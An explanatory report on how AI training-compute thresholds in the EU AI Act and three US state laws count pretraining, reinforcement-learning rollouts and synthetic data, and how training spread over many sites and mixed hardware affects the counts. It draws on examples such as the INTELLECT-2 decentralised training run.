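# Can training compute thresholds still track AI capability when training is spread over mixed hardware and many sites?

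## What is a training compute threshold, and why do laws use one?

A training compute threshold is an amount of computation that determines whether a rule about artificial intelligence applies. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and the total is the model's training compute. If the total exceeds the threshold, the developer may have to notify a regulator or test the model for dangerous abilities. Some proposed treaties would ban the training altogether. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. A US executive order of October 2023 set one of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

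Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, Institute for Law & AI, 2025) compares the FLOP total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's speed to how fast the car is going. An Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). At that rate, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold.

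Legislators set these thresholds when most of the computation behind a leading model went into one long run on one large group of chips. Developers can now divide the work among different kinds of chips in different places. Whether the total amount of computation still tracks what a model can do depends partly on what is counted and partly on the purpose it serves in the law.

### How developers make a model

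A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that software combines with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Training means adjusting the parameters until the predictions are good.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The remaining error is called the pretraining loss. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples.

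Reinforcement learning (RL) is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code. A program, a person or another model scores these attempts, called rollouts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. Producing a rollout is inference, meaning that the model runs without changing, so RL alternates between running the model and updating it.

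Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. The computation that made the teacher capable took place earlier, during the teacher's own training.

The chips are mostly GPUs, processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of them, and OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 of the older A100s for GPT-4. A hardware pool is a group of chips that work together on one stage of training. In pretraining, the chips in a pool have to exchange results constantly, so developers have put them side by side on fast networks. The chips usually run at 20% to 60% of their top speed because they spend much of their time moving data or waiting for one another, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben,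 Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

### Estimating the total

For pretraining, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of FLOP needed per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes 4 FLOP per parameter, two to carry the error signal back through the model and two to turn it into a correction for that parameter.

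Take a model with 300 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Then N = 3×10^11 and D = 2×10^13, and

C ≈ 6 × (3×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

A training run of about 3.6 × 10^25 operations uses 3.6 times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the former US threshold of 10^26. It would take about 64 days on 16,384 H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Counting the idle ones would inflate the estimate. The formula also leaves out the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8×10^25 with the short formula and 4.06×10^25 with a detailed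 calculation, a gap of about 6%.

The 6ND formula fits reinforcement learning badly because it assumes a full learning step for every token. Generating a rollout takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the developer may discard many rollouts. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move by self-play took 5.4×10^13 FLOP and learning from it took 10^11, so counting only the learning steps would miss more than 99% of the compute.

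### The case for counting operations

The argument for a compute threshold starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between pretraining compute and a model's loss. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler set out this argument and acknowledge that each step holds only loosely. Some abilities have got worse with scale before recovering, others seem to arrive in jumps, and risk depends heavily on who uses a model and how well society can cope. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Erben and colleagues add that compute helps predict average performance over many tasks but is a poor guide to performance on any single one.

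The case for compute thresholds rests as much on convenience as on compute's correlation with capability. A regulator can learn a model's training compute before the model exists, when nobody can test its abilities. Developers about to commit thousands of chips for months have already settled the architecture and the amount of data, so they can calculate 6ND in advance. Erben and colleagues judge that developers typically know whether a run will cross a threshold one to three weeks before final pretraining begins. Compute is also a single number, and it does not go out of date as test questions do. It is also hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing the model much, but with a given method, using less compute produces a weaker model.

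Another advantage of a high compute threshold is that it spares universities and small firms, because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million in chip time and 10^26 roughly $70 million. This protection weakens over time because, by an estimate they cite, the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning GPUs doubles about every two years.

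Outsiders could in principle check the figure. Pistillo and colleagues point out that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and a record of chip-hours would let a regulator estimate total operations without seeing a developer's data or designs. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

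Counting only pretraining compute assumes that later training adds little. Heim and Koessler recommended this approach partly because scaling laws described pretraining and partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. They acknowledged that pretraining might one day matter less. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that had used about 20% of its compute after pretraining.

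The European Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure, so a single threshold can replace two. For example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5×10^22 FLOP and falls below the threshold, while one with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3×10^23 FLOP and falls above it. The Commission acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and treats the threshold as indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP.

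### Three jobs for one number

How imperfect a proxy can afford to be depends on what happens to a model that crosses the line.

A threshold can work as a filter that picks out models for closer review. Heim and Koessler recommend this use and compare it to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment. A filter can tolerate large errors. If it catches a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary evaluation. If it misses a dangerous one, a regulator with other powers can still step in, as the Commission can under the AI Act by designating a model below the threshold. Even doubling the estimate, from 2×10^25 to 4×10^25, matters little when the thresholds under discussion are ten times apart. A filter tracks capability well enough if, at any given time, the most capable models are among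 those trained with the most compute. Training with 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to produce the same capability in 2026 as in 2024, as long as someone updates the threshold. Erben and colleagues would set it to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The filter fails if developers find a way to build leading models with modest compute totals.

A threshold can also trigger fixed duties, such as reporting, security measures or a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using the threshold to trigger audits before a training run starts, and authorising only developers who accept oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems. In these cases, no later evaluation corrects a mistake. A developer just above the line must meet every requirement even if its model is harmless, while a rival just below it has none to meet. The compute total therefore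 has to indicate roughly the same level of capability across developers and over time. This is difficult because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability needs. Small errors in the total also matter. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer who reports 9×10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17×10^25. Heim and Koessler advise attaching only cheap and reversible requirements to a crude measure, and raising the line as the requirements get stricter.

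The AI Act mixes the two. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, but the duties apply in the meantime. The presumed ability is relative to other models, so it is closer to a ranking than to a fixed level.

The third use is a cap, above which nobody may train. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, and the training bans in this literature range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A cap has the least room for error, at least in one direction, because the agreement fails at its purpose if someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model below the line. For a cap, tracking capability means that nobody can reach the dangerous level with less compute than the line, by any method. A good average relationship between compute and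 ability is not enough, because a single exception defeats the cap. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that such an exception might arise when a model does much more computation while answering. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might then take only 10^24. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but whoever drafts a cap has to allow for such a gap.

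The obvious way to compensate is to lower the threshold, but that makes it harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

### Totals for models, limits for clusters

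Some compute thresholds apply to the size or speed of a cluster, a group of connected chips, instead of counting operations. The 2023 executive order had a reporting rule of this kind as well as one for models. Heim and Koessler note that such a rule covers possession of computing infrastructure, whether the owner uses it to train models or to run them for customers. Treaty proposals often combine a cluster limit with a ban on large training runs, and some set the cluster limit as low as 16 H100s.

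A cluster's speed multiplied by its running time gives its total compute, so a limit on cluster speed restricts how much one site can do in a useful period. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of top speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. An inspector can check such a limit by counting chips, without knowing what the chips have been doing.

A developer can stay within a cluster limit by spreading its hardware over many sites. Suppose it has a hundred sites with 15 H100s each, all within the limit. If the sites could train together as efficiently as a single cluster, which is a large assumption, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 19 days.

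A threshold on the model's total training compute still applies to that developer, because the total does not depend on where the operations took place. But to establish the total, somebody has to know that the hundred sites were working on the same model and have a record of how many operations each one performed. A cloud company that had rented out one of the sites would find about 10^22 FLOP in its own records, a thousandth of the European threshold. Dividing a run so that each part stays below a reporting threshold is called compute structuring.

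## Which stages of training do the laws tell developers to add up?

Totaling a model's training compute requires deciding which computation to include. The European Union has set detailed rules for this, including how to treat training data that the developer discards. The California, New York and Illinois laws, which all set their threshold at 10^26 operations, each address it in a single, nearly identical sentence. All four laws cover pretraining, fine-tuning and RL, but none mentions rollouts.

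### The European count

According to a recital to the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, the compute counted toward the 10^25 threshold includes activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training examples produced by a model).

The European Commission reads this passage broadly in its 2025 guidelines. Developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, in particular any used directly to update its parameters. They should also count compute used to generate synthetic data, including data they reject. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. Publicly accessible synthetic data are exempt, since a developer may be unable to tell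 them from other public text. A developer that merges the parameters of several models, or starts from existing ones, adds the compute that went into those models.

The guidelines leave out several kinds of computation:

- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
- exploratory research that helped only through what the staff learned from it;
- failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards;
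- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during RL;
- the training of a teacher model used in distillation;
- the repetition of calculations to save memory.

Rejected samples and failed experiments can be hard to tell apart, but they are counted differently. If a developer generates a batch of data and keeps one sample in a hundred, the compute used for the whole batch counts. If it judges the batch worthless, changes its method and starts again, the compute used for the first batch is left out of the total.

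The annex on counting does not mention reinforcement learning or rollouts by name, but the general rule appears to cover rollouts because they contribute to the model's capabilities. Rollouts also resemble private synthetic data, since the model generates them and the developer trains on some and discards the rest. The guidelines leave a smaller gap by excluding the compute for training a reward model without addressing the compute for running it on every rollout.

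The Commission uses a narrower total for the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose status. It includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which seems to leave out synthetic data generation and rollouts. A model with 9×10^22 FLOP of parameter updates and 3×10^22 FLOP of data generation would therefore fall below the threshold, although its combined total is 1.2×10^23 FLOP.

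The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### One sentence in three American laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model with general uses) whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has the same definition. So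 does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

These statutes mention reinforcement learning (RL), which the EU's annex does not, but they don't mention synthetic data, failed experiments or auxiliary models. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes rollouts, because RL cannot happen without them. A developer could still argue that rollouts don't count because a model is "trained" only when its parameters change.

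Whether developers count the tokens a model generates during RL (rollouts) can decide whether the model falls under the law. For example, a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 12 trillion pretraining tokens takes 7.2×10^25 FLOP to pretrain by the 6ND formula. Generating another 12 trillion tokens during RL, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, adds 2.4×10^25. Training on 3 trillion of those tokens, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, adds 1.8×10^25. The total is 1.14×10^26 FLOP with the rollouts, which puts the model under all three laws, and 9.0×10^25 without them, which puts it under none.

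| Computation | EU, 10^25 line | EU, 10^23 line | California, New York and Illinois, 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| RL: updating the model | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| RL: generating rollouts | Not named; general rule appears to cover it | Not named; probably excluded | Not named; probably part of "computing for" RL |
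| Private synthetic data | Counts, with rejected samples | Probably excluded | Not named |
| Public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded | Not named |
| Failed or exploratory experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Not named |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Excluded | Excluded | Not named |

The European Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is a form of inference. *Beyond Training* describes the European threshold as not addressing inference, which is accurate only for the computation a model performs when it answers users after release.

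### Who reports, and what the number sets off

The European duty falls on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pretraining run starts. A provider that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving its estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method. A provider that expects to stay below must keep tracking its compute. This matters for models that receive a lot of RL, which may pass the threshold months after pretraining ends.

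The American states define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model above the compute threshold. A large frontier developer is one that also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. In California and New York, a developer qualifies as a frontier developer once it starts a training run for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

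| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the line triggers | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports | As in California | As in California |
| Extra duties for large developers | None based on revenue | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | As in California, plus an ownership and contact statement every two years | As in California, plus a yearly ownership and contact statement and a yearly independent audit |
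| Deadlines | Notification within two weeks | Transparency report by release; incidents within 15 days | Transparency report by release; incidents within 72 hours | Transparency report by release; incidents within 72 hours |
| Must the developer report its compute total? | Yes | No | Not under the statute | Not under the statute |
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

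The laws differ on whether developers must report the total, and the difference matters a lot in practice. In the American states, the total determines whether a developer is covered, but the developer calculates it privately. The transparency report includes details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and the ownership statements in New York and Illinois cover owners and contacts. An agency that suspected a developer of stopping its count at 9×10^25 would have no declared figure to examine. New York's new oversight office may write further reporting rules, so it could ask for one.

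The EU's enforcement powers also came later than the duties they enforce. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

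### One lifecycle, and the one-third rule

The Commission starts a model's lifecycle at the large pretraining run that builds its general abilities. The lifecycle does not include smaller experimental runs before that. Everything the provider later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, counts as work on the same model, whether before or after release. A developer therefore cannot pretrain in one data centre, run RL in another and present the results as two models with smaller compute totals.

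It is unclear whether compute used after release counts. The recital refers to activities "prior to deployment", which suggests that it does not. The Commission's guidelines instruct providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle and to notify if the total crosses the threshold, which suggests that it does. The Commission's reading is stricter, and a developer that updates a released model every few weeks would be unwise to rely on the recital.

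The Commission applies a different rule to an outside company that modifies a model. It treats the company as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3.6×10^25 FLOP, that cutoff is 1.2×10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3×10^22 FLOP otherwise.

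The threshold is relative to the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only its modification. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified version has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach a third of the original compute and calls the criterion forward-looking.

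The rule leaves gaps when several companies work on a model in turn. If the original took 8×10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5×10^24, the total is 1.05×10^25 FLOP, which is over the systemic-risk line. The modifier added only 31% of the original compute, less than one third, so the criterion does not make it a provider, and the original provider did not do the extra work. Four successive modifiers could each add 30% of the original compute, more than doubling the total, without any of them passing one third. The guidelines do not cover such chains. The Commission could still respond, because its underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model, with compute only as an indicator, and because it can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds.

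The American laws have no such fraction. In California and New York, a firm counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass 10^26, so a firm that buys or downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it lightly is outside the definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York's law does not treat companies as frontier developers if they only host, license or build on other developers' models. Illinois words its definition more loosely, as a person who "trains" a frontier model using compute that meets the specification. That specification includes the original run, so it is less clear there that a fine-tuner may ignore compute someone else used.

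### Contesting the European classification

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption of systemic risk must include its arguments with its notification and carries the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission wants benchmark scores, or forecasts if training is not finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use.

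The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It takes account of how far the total exceeds the threshold, so a provider has an easier case with a model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP than with one at 10^26. Safeguards do not help the provider's case because, in the Commission's view, a capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep managing.

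If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it sends a draft decision and hears the provider before deciding. If it accepts them, the systemic-risk duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

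This procedure makes the 10^25 threshold less strict than it looks, but it requires a case-by-case review of every model whose developer objects. The number of reviews could grow. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it, despite requests from experts and governments. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation. An internal note had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

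The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, as an effort to simplify the Act and reduce overlaps with other laws. It became applicable on 27 July. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force. Mayer Brown also dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, but the Commission's own document is dated 18 July 2025. The matching day and month suggest that the law firm got the year wrong and that there is no second version.

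### Whether place or type of chip matters

None of the four laws takes into account how many sites a training run used, how far apart they were or which chips they used. The Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its numeric precision, and lets them combine different chips in one estimate.

Hardware might still affect the total, because the laws define an operation differently. The American statutes count both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. Developers often run models on 8-bit integers to generate text faster. If a developer produced its rollouts that way, the American wording would cover those operations, but the European guidelines do not address them.

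New York nearly made hardware matter in another way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators revise it, and she signed the revision on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The December version covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The law could therefore have covered a training run on expensive chips but not the same run on cheaper ones. The December version also covered some models distilled from frontier models. The revised text has neither provision.

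Spreading a training run over many sites could bring it under more laws. New York's act applies to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state, and Illinois uses the same phrase for its filing requirement. One pool of chips in New York that generates rollouts may be enough to count as partial development there. The AI Act instead applies when a provider places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based.

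Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, was the only American rule that took physical sites into account. It set a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for models and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It did not specify which stages of training count toward these thresholds.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. This applied to machines in a single data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed. At 40% of it, they would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the threshold covered sites that could complete a reportable training run in about a month.

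The cluster threshold was easy to avoid because it covered only machines in the same data centre. A company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would have exceeded the threshold in total but had no cluster to report. For any training run across both sites, the government would have had only the developer's own count of the compute used.

### Runs without a single developer

A compute total for the whole model is useful only if someone is responsible for adding it up. When a company trains on both its own chips and rented ones, the company is responsible. Responsibility is less clear when many independent participants contribute hardware to one training run.

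When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which then places it on the market, the Commission decides case by case who the provider is. It is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. This works for a project with a lead institution, but it does not settle who the provider is when volunteers join over the internet, nobody directs them and someone eventually uploads the finished parameters.

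New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If twenty participants each contribute 10^25 operations to one model, the group can be a frontier developer, although each member used only a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. Neither statute explains how closely participants must cooperate to be acting in concert. California's SB 53 does not list "person" among its definitions, which makes it harder to add the contributions together, because its threshold depends on how much compute "the person" used.

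Even where the group counts as one developer, enforcement is weak. A group of volunteers is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue, so it would owe only a transparency report and incident reports. The civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers, both in the New York State Senate's text and in the Illinois General Assembly's text of the penalty section that the Illinois Senate passed.

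## Why does one model's training now run on several pools of hardware?

Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of a model's training, and it divides easily into jobs that can run on separate groups of chips far apart. Pretraining still works best on one pool of tightly connected chips, but the largest developers have begun to spread it across several sites because it is hard to get enough power in one place.

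### Why pretraining works best on one cluster

In pretraining, groups of chips split each batch of text among them. Each group has a full copy of the model and uses its part of the batch to compute a gradient, the list of small corrections that would reduce the model's error on that part. Before starting the next batch, the groups average their gradients and all apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. Engineers call this data parallelism. A leading model is also too large for one chip, so developers split its layers, and even individual matrix multiplications, among the many chips in each group. Those chips have to exchange results many times per batch.

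A developer can't avoid frequent averaging by using very large batches, because beyond a certain size extra text barely improves the correction. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a 2025 study by a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest useful batch for a hypothetical run on 2,000 trillion tokens is about 1.1 billion tokens, which means about 1.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days would leave 4.8 seconds per update. To keep the slowdown under 5%, the sites would have to exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second.

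The model in that example has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and its gradients take up 144 terabytes at two bytes each. Epoch AI calculates that sites linked by an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection could exchange gradients within a second only for a model of up to about 560 million parameters. Distance also adds delay, since light in a fibre-optic cable travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Newer methods such as DiLoCo let sites train separately for longer before combining their changes, though this makes training somewhat less efficient.

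### How RL divides into pools

The RL cycle of attempts, scores and updates runs across several machines in five steps:

1. A coordinating program sends tasks to the rollout workers, servers that each hold a copy of the model.
2. The workers generate several attempts at each task.
3. A grader scores the attempts, for example by running code against tests or comparing a final answer with the correct one.
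4. The learner, a pool of closely connected chips, uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights (its parameters).
5. The learner sends the new weights to the workers.

Only the fourth step resembles pretraining. Each attempt is independent, so the workers don't have to exchange anything with one another. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *INTELLECT-3*, built at Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training. Once they ran each rollout server independently, output rose in proportion to the number of servers. Their model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and started from a base model by the Chinese company Z.ai. For RL they used 60 servers, 16 for the learner and 44 for rollouts, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips. One training step, with 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks, took about 25 minutes.

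The table compares traffic for a 32-billion-parameter model. The gradient figure comes from *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), and the full-weight figure comes from *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). The other two sizes are rough estimates.

| Stage | What travels | Size | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
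| Pretraining | Gradients, between groups of chips | 128 GB per group | Every few seconds |
| RL | 4,096 finished rollouts of 10,000 tokens, from workers to learner | About 0.2 GB | Every 20 to 30 minutes |
| RL | New weights, from learner to each worker | 62 GB | Every 20 to 30 minutes |
| RL | Only the weights that changed | Roughly 1 GB, if savings on smaller models carry over | Every 20 to 30 minutes |

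The reduction in the last row comes from rounding. The learner stores each weight as a 32-bit number, but the workers use 16-bit copies, which are too coarse to record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A typical RL update moves a weight by about 3×10^-6, while a weight of 0.01 would have to move about 4×10^-5, or 13 times as far, before its 16-bit copy changed. Miahi and Belilovsky measured this in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one update to the next. The learner can therefore send only the 1% that changed, and the workers end up with exactly the same model as if it had sent every weight. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this shrinks the message from 14 GB to 140 MB. With 50 seconds of computation between messages, keeping the chips busy 90% of the time takes a connection of about 0.2 gigabits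 per second, compared with about 20 gigabits per second for the full weights. Miahi and Belilovsky also ran the method over the public internet.

Workers can also keep generating with slightly old weights while new ones are on the way. Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that delays of up to four steps did not slow its learning. Senghaas and colleagues let workers switch to new weights in the middle of a rollout, because each step took more than twice as long when they couldn't. They discarded any rollout that spanned more than eight versions of the model.

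This makes rollouts a good job for older or slower chips. A worker needs memory for the weights but not for gradients, and it doesn't need a fast link to other workers. A slow chip produces fewer rollouts but doesn't hold up the fast ones. Generating a rollout is also the same kind of work as answering a customer's query, so a developer can use one set of chips for both. The method does not depend on Nvidia chips either. *RLAX* (2025) describes large-scale RL on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

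Senghaas and colleagues found that when the learner and the workers run on separate pools, they can assign quite different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. This mismatch could crash a run after several days, so they excluded tokens whose two probabilities differed too much. The INTELLECT-2 team recalculated the probabilities on the learner's chips, which adds operations that a count based on generated tokens would miss.

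### INTELLECT-2: rollouts from outside contributors

INTELLECT-2 shows how far this division can go. Jaghouar and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gave it further RL on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks. The learner ran on a cluster they controlled, while anyone with suitable hardware could generate rollouts over the internet. After each step, relay servers took 14 minutes on average to send the new weights to the contributors' machines. The experiments lasted two weeks in total. The acknowledgements list 18 contributors by name or online handle, apparently including at least one of the paper's authors.

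Strangers might cheat, for instance by running a cheaper model. The team used several checks:

- Each worker submitted fingerprints of the model's internal state, one for every 32 tokens. A trusted validator ran the finished text through the correct model and compared the results. This exposes a different or compressed model, and it can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator processes all the tokens at once.
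- A contributor might write the text with a small model and then run it through the correct one to get valid fingerprints. Validators therefore looked at how likely the chosen tokens were under the correct model.
- To stop contributors from cutting rollouts short, validators accepted an ending only at the maximum length or where the model gave the end marker a probability above 0.1.
- Software picked each task from the contributor's address and the step number, so nobody could choose easy ones.

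Validators checked a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute. Contributors who failed were penalized and removed from the pool.

The finished model was slightly better than QwQ-32B at mathematics and programming. It scored 78.8 against 76.6 on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and 67.8 against 66.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The two models were level on the 2025 AIME questions, and the new model did worse on a test of following instructions, scoring 81.5 against 83.4. It also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of the aims. Jaghouar and colleagues think large gains were hard to get because QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of RL. The run is good evidence that outsiders can supply usable rollouts, but only weak evidence that training on them produces a much better model.

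They put the compute for rollouts at about 4.5 times the compute for learning. That is surprisingly high, because at 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to learn from it, the run would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for each one it trained on. Part of the explanation may be that the team discarded every task on which all 16 attempts succeeded or all failed, since these give the learner nothing to compare. The ratio may also partly measure chip time rather than arithmetic operations. Even at 4.5 to 1, a generous estimate of the total is about 4×10^22 FLOP, or 1/250 of the European threshold. This assumes a step every 22 minutes for the full two weeks and 10,000 tokens per rollout.

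Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, on 512 chips in a single cluster, although it kept the separate pools. Work in 2026 has aimed to make decentralised RL more reliable and reduce its communication. *AuroraRL* (2026) presents a fault-tolerant system for RL over a decentralised network. Miahi and Belilovsky split the learner among groups of chips that combined their changes only every few updates. They cut traffic between the groups more than 17-fold compared with DiLoCo, but their models were smaller than INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI finds that training over the internet is growing about twentyfold a year but thinks its developers are unlikely to gather frontier-scale compute this decade.

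### How much compute goes to each stage

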